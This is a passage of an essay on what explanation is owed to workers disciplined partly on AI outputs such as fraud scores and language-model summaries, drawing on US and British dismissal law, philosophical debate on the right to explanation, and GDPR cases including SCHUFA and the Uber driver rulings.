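# What explanation is owed to someone disciplined partly on an AI system's output

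## What fairness requires before someone is disciplined

Employers, online platforms and universities use AI systems to look for misconduct and rate performance, and some punish people partly because of what those systems produce. The punishment may be a warning, a suspension, a failed course or the loss of a job. Under procedural fairness, the accused can expect notice of the charge, sight of the evidence, a hearing before someone with an open mind, reasons, and an appeal. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision-maker reaches a result, not whether the result is right. Courts and legislatures developed these requirements for human accusers and paper files. They are hard to apply to an AI system's output (anything the system produces about a person, from a number to a finished letter) because the manager who relies on it may not know how the system produced it. This raises the question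 of what explanation the decision-maker owes the accused, and whether the decision-maker can get it from the system.

In an invented case, a call centre employs a clerk to approve refunds. Software scores each clerk from 0 to 100 for the risk of refund fraud, and the company flags everyone above 80. This clerk scores 86. A language model, a program that writes text in reply to a request, then summarises the clerk's file (refund records, call notes and an old warning about lateness) in two pages. A manager reads the summary, holds a hearing and dismisses the clerk for fraud.

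The company used AI at three points in this case and could have used it at two more. The first was the score, a number that the manager may treat as evidence. The second was the flag, which shows only that 86 is above a threshold somebody at the company set, but without it nobody would have opened the file. The third was the summary, which makes no accusation, but a manager who reads it instead of the file knows only what it includes. If the company had also asked the language model for a recommendation, the manager would have gone into the hearing with a proposed result. If the manager had used the model to draft the dismissal letter, the clerk would have received reasons written by a program. Each use affects a different duty, so a safeguard that works for the flag may not work for the letter.

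Only rough figures exist for how often employers discipline people partly on an AI system's output. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about software that does part of a manager's job. Of these managers, 14% reported tools for sanctioning poor work and 23% reported tools for rewarding good work. These figures may overstate the use of AI because the survey counted software with no AI in it, but they may also understate it because the survey's fifteen categories leave out managers who paste a file into a chatbot.

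### Public employees in the United States

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid public bodies to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A job counts as property if another source of law, usually a state statute, gives the employee a right to keep it. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court considered what such an employee must get before dismissal.

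James Loudermill, a school security guard, had written on his job application that he had no felony conviction. Eleven months after the Cleveland school board hired him, a routine check of its records revealed a 1968 conviction for grand larceny, and the board dismissed him by letter for dishonesty without asking for his side. He later told a referee appointed by the city's civil service commission that he had thought the conviction was for a misdemeanour. The referee recommended giving him his job back, but the full commission upheld the dismissal. The US Supreme Court found his story plausible, since he had received only a fine and a suspended six-month sentence, and let his constitutional claim go ahead. The Court held that a public employer must give oral or written notice of the charges, explain its evidence, and let the employee answer before dismissing someone who could be dismissed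 only for cause.

The hearing need not resemble a trial. The justices described it as an "initial check against mistaken decisions", meant to establish reasonable grounds for believing that the charges are true and support dismissal. They required so little because Ohio law provided for a full hearing afterwards. They thought that requiring more beforehand would intrude too far on the government's interest in quickly removing an unsatisfactory employee.

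Loudermill's case resembles the clerk's. The record that started Loudermill's case was accurate, but no record could settle whether he had lied. A fraud score leaves even more doubt, because the software may have calculated 86 correctly even if the clerk stole nothing.

If the clerk worked for a city water department under a statute that allows dismissal only for cause, the manager would have to explain the evidence, including the score. The US Supreme Court had no occasion in 1985 to consider how detailed an explanation of a score must be. If the manager says only "You scored 86", the clerk can do nothing but deny the charge. Told "You sent 41 refunds to one card", the clerk can reply that the card belongs to a hotel chain that cancels bookings in bulk. The majority wanted a hearing before dismissal because the employee's side of the story helps the employer get the facts right and use its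 discretion well. That purpose favours telling the clerk about the 41 refunds, though this is an inference that the opinion does not state.

Two justices wanted more protection than the majority required. Justice Marshall would have let employees cross-examine witnesses before their wages stopped whenever testimony was seriously in dispute. Justice Brennan pointed out that neither Loudermill nor the other employee in the case, a bus mechanic who had failed an eye test, had contested the basic facts, so the majority had left open what happens when an employee does. Such an employee, he wrote, may need the chance to produce contrary records or to challenge the source of the accusation. The clerk who says "I did not do it" is in that position. An American public worker facing an AI-generated accusation can therefore count on the minimum that *Loudermill* sets, but can only argue for a right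 to test the system behind the accusation.

That argument would rely on the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the source of the balancing test used in *Loudermill*. George Eldridge received disability benefits until a state agency decided from medical reports that he had recovered. He argued that he was entitled to a full evidentiary hearing before the payments stopped. To decide such claims, a court weighs the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, together with the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Eldridge lost. His need was likely to be less than that of a person on welfare, he would get back pay if he won later, and the decision to stop benefits relied mostly on reports by doctors who had examined the patient. The agency had also sent him its reasons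 and offered him a chance to respond, and its rules let any representative he chose see his file.

Both the employer and the clerk could draw on *Eldridge*. The employer would say that a risk score is like a medical report, standardised, documented and impersonal, so a written exchange is enough. The clerk would answer that a doctor examines the patient and can explain a diagnosis, while nobody examined the clerk. Fraud also depends on intent, so credibility matters. The US Supreme Court distinguished Eldridge's case from that of welfare claimants, who do get an oral hearing before losing benefits, partly because credibility so often matters in welfare decisions. The clerk's argument seems stronger. *Eldridge* helps the clerk most, though, on a point that the government won. The Court found the paper procedure fair partly because the claimant's side could see everything the agency had relied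 on, so an employer who withholds the basis of a score cannot use that reasoning.

### Employees in Britain

British law on dismissal also covers private employers. An employee with enough service can bring a claim of unfair dismissal to an employment tribunal. If the alleged reason is misconduct, the tribunal starts from the test in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *British Home Stores Ltd v Burchell* (1978). The tribunal considers whether the employer actually believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and had investigated as much as was reasonable in the circumstances by the time it formed the belief. The judges stressed that no tribunal had decided, or needed to decide, whether Miss Burchell was guilty.

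The judgment's statement that the employer must prove all three elements is out of date, because Parliament changed the burden of proof in 1980. The employer now has to prove only its reason for the dismissal, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal pointed out in *British Telecommunications PLC v Daniels*. Reasonable grounds and reasonable investigation remain part of the inquiry, but the employer no longer has to prove them.

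A clerk who never stole anything can still lose at the tribunal if the manager sincerely and reasonably believed otherwise after a reasonable investigation. Showing that the score was wrong is therefore not enough. The tribunal considers whether a reasonable employer would have found the mistake at the time or declined to rely on the score. An explanation given before the decision helps the clerk more than one given afterwards, because a clerk who knows which refunds raised the score can tell the manager what to check. A manager who then checks nothing will struggle to show that the investigation was reasonable. A manager who cannot say what the score measures will also struggle to explain why it supports a belief in theft.

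The steps come from Acas' *Code of Practice on discipline and grievance procedures* (2015). Acas is the public body that advises on workplace disputes in Britain, and tribunals must take its Code into account. An employer that finds a case to answer should notify the employee in writing, with enough information to prepare a reply and normally with copies of any written evidence. At the meeting, the employer should explain the complaint and go through the evidence. The employee can ask questions, present evidence, call witnesses and bring a colleague or union representative. Where practicable, different people should investigate and run the hearing. Only a manager with authority to dismiss should take that decision, and the employer should give the employee the reasons as soon as possible. Wherever possible, a manager with no earlier part in the case should hear any appeal. An employer should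 follow these steps even when the accusation is gross misconduct, such as theft.

If the call centre followed the Acas Code, the clerk would probably see the score and the summary before the meeting, since both are naturally read as written evidence. Breaking the Code does not by itself make an employer liable, but if the employee wins a claim, the tribunal may raise the award by up to 25% for the employer's unreasonable failure to comply. It may also cut the award by up to 25% if the employee unreasonably failed to comply. Tribunals allow for an employer's size and resources, so a shop with five staff will not have to find a separate investigator.

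The 2015 Acas Code doesn't mention AI. In July 2026 Acas (2026) published a draft replacement for consultation and asked whether the use of AI in disciplinary and grievance processes raises issues that the Code or its accompanying guidance should address. The consultation closed on 23 September. In *Consulting on updates to the Acas disciplinary and grievance Code*, David Taylor, who leads the revision at Acas, says he expects the new Code to take effect in 2027. Until then, the general rules have to cover the use of AI.

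### Who gets little of this

Most American workers get almost none of this protection, because the constitutional guarantee binds government and most people work for private employers. In every state except Montana, private jobs are at-will by default, which means the employer can dismiss someone at any time, for any reason or none, unless the law forbids the reason, as it does with race. A union agreement or an individual contract may promise more. Without one, the general law of dismissal would allow a private call centre in Ohio to dismiss the clerk on the basis of the 86 without mentioning the number or holding a hearing. A government job does not guarantee due process by itself either. The US Supreme Court noted in *Loudermill* that the due process clause does not apply where the employer's power to dismiss is entirely discretionary.

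In Britain, an employee whose job ends before 1 January 2027 needs two years' service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal or to have a right to request written reasons. From that date both periods fall to six months, according to the British government's guidance page *Unfair dismissal rights*, and the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal is removed. The changes cover England, Scotland and Wales but not Northern Ireland, which makes its own law on the subject. The date the employment ends determines which rules apply, as the law firm Browne Jacobson's *ERA 2025 further details on changes to unfair dismissal protections* explains. A clerk with fourteen months' service could therefore bring an ordinary claim if the job ended in February 2027, but not if it ended in November 2026.

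Until an employee reaches the service threshold, an employer can ignore *Burchell* with little legal risk. From their first day, employees can still bring claims for discrimination or for dismissal on one of the grounds that Parliament has made automatically unfair. Data protection law also gives people some rights to information about an output, whatever their length of service. People whom British law classes as workers but not as employees, including some drivers for ride-hailing apps, cannot claim ordinary unfair dismissal however long they stay. The 25% adjustment does not apply to them either, as Acas acknowledges in its consultation, although its draft Code mostly addresses "workers" as a matter of good practice.

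### Who owes the explanation

Where these duties apply, they fall on the decision-maker, the person or body that imposes the discipline and answers for it. *Loudermill* obliges the employer to explain its evidence, *Burchell* concerns the employer's belief, and Acas wants the decision made by a manager with the authority to make it. Neither an AI system nor its vendor can bear these duties. The vendor is not the clerk's employer and made no decision about the clerk.

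Among managers who use software to manage staff, 28% told the OECD that accountability for a wrong decision was unclear, the most common complaint in the survey. The law of dismissal settles this fairly simply by making the employer accountable. A harder problem is that 27% of the managers said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. These managers owe the employee an explanation of evidence they do not understand.

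Rhodes and Hornsey (2026), in *Generative AI and dismissal*, advise British employers to keep language models out of the assessment of guilt altogether. They argue that *Burchell* requires a genuine belief, that a program which predicts the next word cannot hold one, and that a manager who adopts its conclusion may be unable to show a belief of their own. A summary that leaves out context or misstates the evidence also weakens the grounds for that belief. They would let a manager use a language model only after reaching a decision, to help draft the letter, and they warn that the employee can probably obtain the prompts and replies in the tribunal.

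This is cautious advice from a law firm. *Burchell* does not forbid a manager to read a summary. A manager who reads the model's two pages, then opens the refund records and listens to the clerk, can form a genuine belief on reasonable grounds, much as one who starts from a human investigator's report can. The argument from belief is also weaker against the fraud score than against the summary, because the score contains no reasoning about guilt and is only evidence for the manager to weigh. Rhodes and Hornsey are plainly right about the manager who reads only the summary and agrees with it. If a tribunal asked what persuaded them, that manager would have to point to the summary and could not vouch for anything in it.

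If the company that built the fraud score treats its workings as a trade secret and tells the call centre only the number, the call centre still has to explain its evidence and, in a tribunal, defend its grounds. It could write a right to explanations into the purchase contract, look for corroboration (evidence that does not come from the same system, such as a customer who says the refund never arrived), or leave the score out of the case. If it does none of these and dismisses the clerk, the clerk's complaint is against the call centre, regardless of what the vendor refused to disclose.

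## Three meanings of explanation, and why any is owed

Suppose the dismissed clerk writes to the call centre and asks for an explanation. The company could explain how the software arrived at 86, set out its evidence that the clerk stole money, or explain why stealing from refunds deserves dismissal rather than a final warning. Each of these is an explanation in ordinary English, and a company that has given one of them may sincerely think it has answered the letter.

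"Explanation" can mean three things here. A model explanation describes what made the AI system produce its output. A justification gives the reasons the person deserves the discipline under the rules that apply. Evidence is whatever supports the claim that the misconduct happened.

### Each without the others

A model explanation can be complete and accurate even when the clerk is innocent. Suppose the vendor cooperates fully and truthfully explains that its software compares each clerk's refunds with those of colleagues, and that three features raised this clerk's score: 41 refunds to one card, many refunds after ten at night, and a high average amount. The clerk now knows why the score is 86, but nobody has shown that any money went missing. As before, the card belongs to the hotel chain, which cancels its bookings late in the evening.

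Evidence against an employee can be entirely independent of the software. For example, a customer complains that a £200 refund never arrived, and the bank traces the money to an account in the clerk's name. The case against the clerk would be just as strong if the software vendor refused to disclose anything or went out of business.

Proof that someone broke a rule does not settle the penalty, though. The records may show that the clerk refunded a customer two days after the deadline to calm him when he was shouting. Whether that deserves dismissal depends on what the staff handbook says, how the company treated other clerks who did the same, and how long this one has worked there without trouble. An employer can also justify a penalty without evidence that the offence happened. "Clerks handle customers' money unsupervised, so we dismiss for any theft, even a first one" is a good reason,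 and the clerk may accept it while denying that any theft took place.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, identify a further gap in model explanations by distinguishing inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. An inscrutable model is too complex for people to follow from inputs to output, even with full access to it. A nonintuitive model may be easy to follow, but nobody can sensibly explain why its rules hold. They discuss a study which found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could truthfully tell a worker that using the supplied browser lowered their score. The worker would know the rule but not whether it was fair to apply it. Selbst and Barocas argue that most laws and techniques for explaining models describe how a model reaches its results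 but not why it should reach them that way.

People usually cross the gap by intuition, and sometimes that works. Researchers who trained a model to predict complications from pneumonia found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knew a little about asthma could see that something was wrong. Patients with asthma did better because they monitored their breathing, went to hospital sooner and got faster treatment. But intuition can also lead people to accept bad rules that come with a good story. One well-known image model separated wolves from huskies mainly by whether there was snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing about it they disagreed over which animal had the snow, which suggests that they would have found the opposite story equally convincing.

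A manager who learns that late refunds raise the fraud score is in much the same position. Thieves might prefer the quiet hours, or the night shift might deal with the hotels. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built a model, which alternatives they rejected and why, so that outsiders can judge the choice of rules as well as the rules themselves. This documentation would help a company decide whether to buy the software, but it would not show that this clerk took anything.

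### Catching mistakes

The most practical argument for owing people an explanation is that it prevents wrong decisions, which was also the purpose of the hearing in *Loudermill*. The accused can correct a mistake only after learning what the employer is relying on. This argument mostly supports disclosing evidence, but it also supports a model explanation when the score is part of the evidence, and a justification when the penalty may be the mistake.

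Critics doubt that explanations are needed to reduce mistakes. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes their view that users of a sufficiently reliable system need no explanation, and that insisting on one may do harm by keeping out a more accurate system. The critics often point to medicine, where doctors have long used effective treatments without knowing why they worked. In the call centre case, they would argue that if the software identifies thieves better than managers do, the company will dismiss fewer innocent people by trusting it.

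Buijsman agrees that the standard is better outcomes but denies that accuracy alone produces them, because a person usually makes the decision using the system's output. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants were paid extra for correctly judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. Their accuracy was 55.5% without the advice and 53.9% with it, because participants who disagreed with the system kept their own answer 72% of the time. The experiment shows how an accurate system can fail to improve decisions, but it does not show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that the explanations now available usually fall short of improving outcomes, and concludes that people must be able to explain the decision, not the system. An employer could still use opaque software in a way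 that lets a person explain the result without referring to it. At the call centre, the score might prompt somebody to open the file, and the manager would then decide based on the refund records and the clerk's answers.

Accuracy is also an average over many people, while a disciplinary hearing concerns one. If the software flags 200 clerks and is right about 190, the other ten need a way to show that they were wrongly flagged, and they can do that only with facts about their own refunds.

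Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision about an individual. They think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right, and argue that in most others an explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They are writing about algorithmic decisions in general, but such cases seem common in discipline, because the accusation concerns what one person did and meant, and that person holds part of the evidence. An employer could therefore owe the clerk an explanation even if a rejected loan applicant has no general right to one.

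### Human managers are opaque too

Nobody expects a manager to produce a record of what went on in their brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human deciders are. They review evidence that human decision-making also has many transparency problems. Young (2022) reports a similar view from Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, that people object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

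Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the objection to two premises before attacking it. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Even if both premises were true of model explanations, the employer would still owe the clerk evidence. A supervisor who says "I just knew it was theft" can no more account for that feeling than the call centre can account for the 86. A British tribunal applying *Burchell* would be unlikely to accept either alone as reasonable grounds for belief. Whether the suspicion came from a person or a program, the employer has to find other evidence, in the records or from a witness.

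The objection therefore counts against a demand to see everything inside a model, which has no counterpart for human managers, but not against a demand for evidence and justification. Where the law of dismissal applies, it already requires managers to provide both.

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations call for a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for people. There are at least two reasons to apply a higher standard in disciplinary cases. First, a biased supervisor harms one team, while a faulty score can flag clerks in every call centre that bought the software. Second, the clerk can question a supervisor at the hearing but can't question a score. The supervisor may rationalise or lie about what they saw, when, and from where, but follow-up questions sometimes expose that.

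### Speaking for oneself

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues for a right on different grounds. The article begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero dies without learning the charge against him, and then turns to a real case. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that rated teachers, to help decide whom to fire. Dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could justify using a measure they could not explain to judge people.

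On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do, and it has to pass three tests. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose no burden that anyone affected could reasonably reject. The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan their conduct to meet those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This interest becomes weighty in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, where those at the top can impose duties and penalties and knowledge of how the hierarchy works is scattered among many people. Opacity threatens the interest because nobody can plan around a rule they do not know, or show that someone misapplied it.

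Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to show that explanations are necessary. Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency that enforces equal employment law. Most applicants with the same result and no lawyer in the family would have done nothing, because a layperson cannot tell from the result alone what might be wrong with using it. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

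The burden on decision-makers is tolerable, according to Vredenburgh, because they need only describe the relevant rules in general terms and give the main reasons for them, without tracing each calculation. They should also provide free experts to help people use the explanation, as a caseworker helps someone claiming welfare. Existing law suggests that employers can bear such duties, since British guidance on discipline already calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action.

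The argument fits some kinds of discipline better than others. A worker with a low performance score may not know what the employer wants, and the rules would help. The clerk already knows the rule against stealing and needs the employer's grounds for thinking that they broke it. Vredenburgh argues that a general account of how an institution decides is often enough, and cites the Australian government's software for finding welfare overpayments. The software treated yearly income as if it were earned evenly, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their notices without individual explanations. But those notices all contained the same mistake, and the recipients knew when they had worked. A clerk who learns only that the software compares refund patterns does not learn which refunds to explain. Vredenburgh also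 takes no position on exactly how far the requirements reach in economic life, so the argument does not show that every private employer owes every dismissed worker an explanation.

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) deny that self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. An explanation that serves self-advocacy must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. They argue that demanding such explanations makes decisions less accurate when nobody can lay down the criteria in advance and the decision-maker has to discover them. For instance, a manager choosing a team leader may judge well without being able to list checkable criteria, and a manager who must list some may fall back on attendance because it is easy to check. Where people are still owed a detailed explanation, Cordasco and Véliz ground the duty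 in legality, fairness and trust.

This objection mostly does not apply to discipline for misconduct, because the employer writes the rules beforehand and then has to establish whether someone broke them. It applies more to a dismissal for "lack of potential". Even then, it is an objection to requiring employers to spell out every element of a judgement, not to telling the worker which incidents counted.

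An explanation that helps an honest clerk may also help a thief. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* considers "gaming the system" among the objections to full transparency, along with lost privacy and lost competitive advantage. If the call centre announces that the software counts refunds to a single card, thieves will use several cards. Vredenburgh would tell people what causes good results, so that they improve those causes and not the proxies that a system measures. That may work for a sales rating, but it doesn't help against fraud, where the thief wants only to avoid detection.

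It helps more to separate what the employer tells all staff from what it tells the accused. The clerk needs the dates, amounts and card number of the 41 refunds, and can answer the charge without knowing how much weight the software gives them. Some information will still leak, since colleagues talk. Employers accept the same drawback when they show a suspect the security footage, which reveals where the camera is.

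### Someone who can answer

If the clerk did steal the money and the company can prove it, an explanation would correct no mistake. Many people would still think it wrong to end the job with a two-line message, and a further argument supports them. Unlike a forecast of next month's refunds, an accusation of misconduct blames somebody. It makes sense to blame only someone who can admit or deny the act, excuse it or apologise. An employer that punishes the clerk without stating the charge and the grounds for it withholds what the clerk needs to reply. So it owes the clerk the grounds even if no reply could change the outcome.

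Selbst and Barocas recognise this value, which they connect with autonomy, dignity and personhood, but set it aside because they find it hard to administer or to weigh against other goods such as accuracy, and think it gives little guidance about which explanation to provide. It gives more guidance in discipline. Someone who must answer for an act needs to know which act, and why it counts as wrong, so they need evidence and a justification. Learning that three variables moved a score from 60 to 86 gives them almost nothing to reply to. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, adds that unexplained decisions in life-changing matters obstruct people in shaping their own lives. A clerk who does not know why they lost their job cannot decide what to change, or what to tell the next employer.

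The clerk also needs someone to answer for the decision. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a person who acts on an AI system's recommendation can be responsible for the decision only if they have an explanation of the recommendation available. On this view, the manager needs a model explanation before the clerk asks for anything. A manager who decides from the refund records alone, as Buijsman recommends, has less need of one.

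Explanation may not be enough, however. *What We Owe to Decision Subjects* (Basl, Behrend and Grant, 2021) observed that moral concern about opaque systems had largely centred on transparency. A later article, *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2025), considers what decision-makers owe beyond transparency and explanation. In a disciplinary hearing, for example, a manager could hand over the score, the records and the handbook, then check their phone while the clerk replies. The clerk would have received every explanation described in this section, but the manager would still have treated them badly.

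### Whether explained decisions feel fairer

Employers also have a selfish reason to explain. Selbst and Barocas summarise research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, who found that people care deeply about how an authority treats them, including whether it is open, consistent and polite. People treated this way may find a proceeding fairer and more tolerable even when they lose.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested whether explanations of automated decisions affect people in a similar way. They invented cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight, or froze their bank account on suspicion of money laundering. They wrote four styles of explanation for these decisions. The first listed how strongly each factor counted for or against the person,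 and the second gave how much a factor would have to change to alter the result. The third described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave statistics for people of the same age, sex or occupation. Participants rated, among other things, whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

Nineteen people discussed the cases in a laboratory. Several found it degrading for a computer to decide such things, and one complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". An online study split 325 people into five groups of 65, and each group saw one style of explanation, or none, across 12 cases. The style made little difference to their ratings, except for how appropriate the factors seemed and, in the loan cases, how fair the process seemed. Another 65 people saw all four styles side by side for the same loan or insurance refusal, and their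 ratings differed by style. Case-based explanations were rated worst, especially compared with explanations that stated what would have changed the result.

An accused worker normally receives one explanation and has nothing to compare it with, so the larger study is closer to the clerk's position. It suggests that the style of an explanation matters less than the facts of the case. People who thought the process fair also tended to think the outcome deserved, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. A 2001 review of 45 studies in organisations and other institutions found a correlation of 0.48 between the same two opinions. Neither figure shows which opinion causes the other.

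Nobody in these experiments lost a job, and none of the cases involved an employee accused of misconduct. Binns and colleagues also dropped a standard question about whether people had been able to express their views, because participants in early tests found it hard to interpret. The experiments therefore cannot show how much a chance to respond matters, and for an accused worker that chance may matter more than the style of the explanation.

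Fairness ratings also don't measure whether an explanation is true. Binns and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves and did not set out to study whether they matched a model's real workings, so a false one might have received the same ratings. Selbst and Barocas see this danger in tools that let people change the inputs and watch a score move, which "could do more to placate than elucidate". Users try a few changes and settle on the simplest rule that fits, even if the model works quite differently. Vredenburgh raises the related worry that a misleading simplification creates an illusion of understanding and leaves more room for unfair decisions. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, go further and call explainable AI "fool's gold", of very little value to policymakers who want transparency.

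The clerk's satisfaction is therefore a poor test of the call centre's explanation. The clerk may read it, thank the manager and leave without the company learning whether it dismissed a thief. The explanation has served its purpose if the clerk uses it to check the refund records and finds that the card belongs to a hotel chain, even if the clerk is still angry.

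## When human review makes a decision more than automatic

In the European Union, how much the clerk can find out about the 86 may depend on how much the manager contributed to the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people special rights against a decision "based solely on automated processing". Most of those rights don't apply if a person took a real part in the decision. Employers therefore have a reason to have someone review the software's output before a dismissal, and courts have had to work out when that person's involvement is enough to make the decision more than automatic.

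### What depends on the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for the person or affect them about as seriously. Dismissal easily meets the second condition because it ends a contract, so arguments about discipline tend to concern whether the decision was solely automated.

The law bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer will struggle to rely on consent, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Other articles require the organisation to disclose that it makes such decisions and to provide "meaningful information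 about the logic involved". The courts have had to settle exactly what that phrase requires.

If human review makes a decision more than automatic, the employee still has the ordinary right to a copy of their personal data, which should include the score. They cannot use Article 22 to demand a second human review, and their right to learn how the software reached the score is at best doubtful.

An employer cannot avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by having someone merely approve the system's output. Joint guidelines from European data protection authorities require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Britain has since replaced its own version of Article 22, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement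 in taking it.

### A score that settles the matter

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice changed what counts as an automated decision, in a case about credit. A German bank had refused a loan to a woman, named in the judgment only as OQ, after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA told her the number and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

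The Court disagreed. It held in case C-634/21 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it did not have that information.

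After *SCHUFA*, having a human at the end of the process is no longer enough to make a decision more than automatic. A bank employee may have signed the refusal of OQ's loan, but that would not have helped SCHUFA if the employee always followed its credit score.

The Court did not define "draws strongly", and the ruling does not apply directly to the call centre. SCHUFA and the bank were separate businesses, each responsible for its own use of the data, whereas a software vendor often processes data on the employer's instructions. If the call centre runs the scoring itself, the gap that troubled the judges does not arise, because the company that dismisses the clerk is also responsible for the score. But it would be odd if an employer could avoid Article 22 by splitting the process between its computer and its manager, when SCHUFA and the bank could not avoid it by splitting the process between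 two companies. The better reading is probably that a score managers almost always follow counts as the decision in both situations.

### The drivers in Amsterdam

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought the main workplace cases on this distinction. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters there. They were challenging deactivation, which is when a platform closes or suspends a worker's account.

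The drivers' first win is weak evidence of how Uber closed their accounts. On 24 February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had dismissed six drivers by solely automated means and ordered it to reinstate them. Uber had not appeared, so the court gave judgment by default without hearing its explanation. The company said it had learned of the case only in April and blamed the drivers' lawyers for not following proper procedure, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021).

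The same court did hear Uber's explanation in March 2021, when it decided a claim by four other drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only raised a signal, which a specialist team then investigated. According to a summary by the law firm De Clercq, two members of the team had to agree before an account was closed. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the drivers did not contest this description, and that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court concluded that humans had made the decisions, and it denied the drivers any information about the software's logic.

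Ola lost on one point in a ruling the same month. Its system automatically deducted money from drivers for rides it judged invalid. The court held that these penalties affected drivers significantly and that no human took part, so Ola had to disclose the main criteria and the role they played. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time any European court had recognised such a right. Strangely, a driver who had lost part of their earnings could learn how the system worked, but one who had lost their whole account could not, because Uber said that two employees had looked at the file.

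The drivers appealed, and this time they contested Uber's description. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had deactivated three of the four by solely automated means. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and that two members of its risk team then reviewed each case under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts as well. The court found that Uber had not explained how these employees influenced the result. It also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown that the Kraków team's part was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account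 permanently.

The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed Uber's statement that it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

The two outcomes depended on proof. The Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show what the Kraków employees did with the files, not that the employees had ignored them. An employer in the same position would need records of which documents the reviewer opened, what the employee said in reply, and how often reviewers had rejected a flag. An interview is an imperfect sign of real review, since a manager can hold one after signing the disciplinary letter, but it is a sensible thing to look for when the accusation is fraud.

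The appeal judges also limited the right to information to solely automated decisions. The GDPR grants information about automated decisions "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, wording that could include decisions which software only helps to make. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), doubts the judges' argument from the English and French versions, which also allow this wider reading, and points out that Austria's data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 without finding full automation. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human finally takes, which describes the clerk's case fairly well. If the Amsterdam reading is right, the threshold determines both whether the clerk can have the decision reconsidered and whether the company must explain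 the score.

In companion rulings on the same day, the court treated several other operations as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The court therefore applied Article 22 to a fraud score eight months before *SCHUFA*.

### Penalties and the 2026 fine

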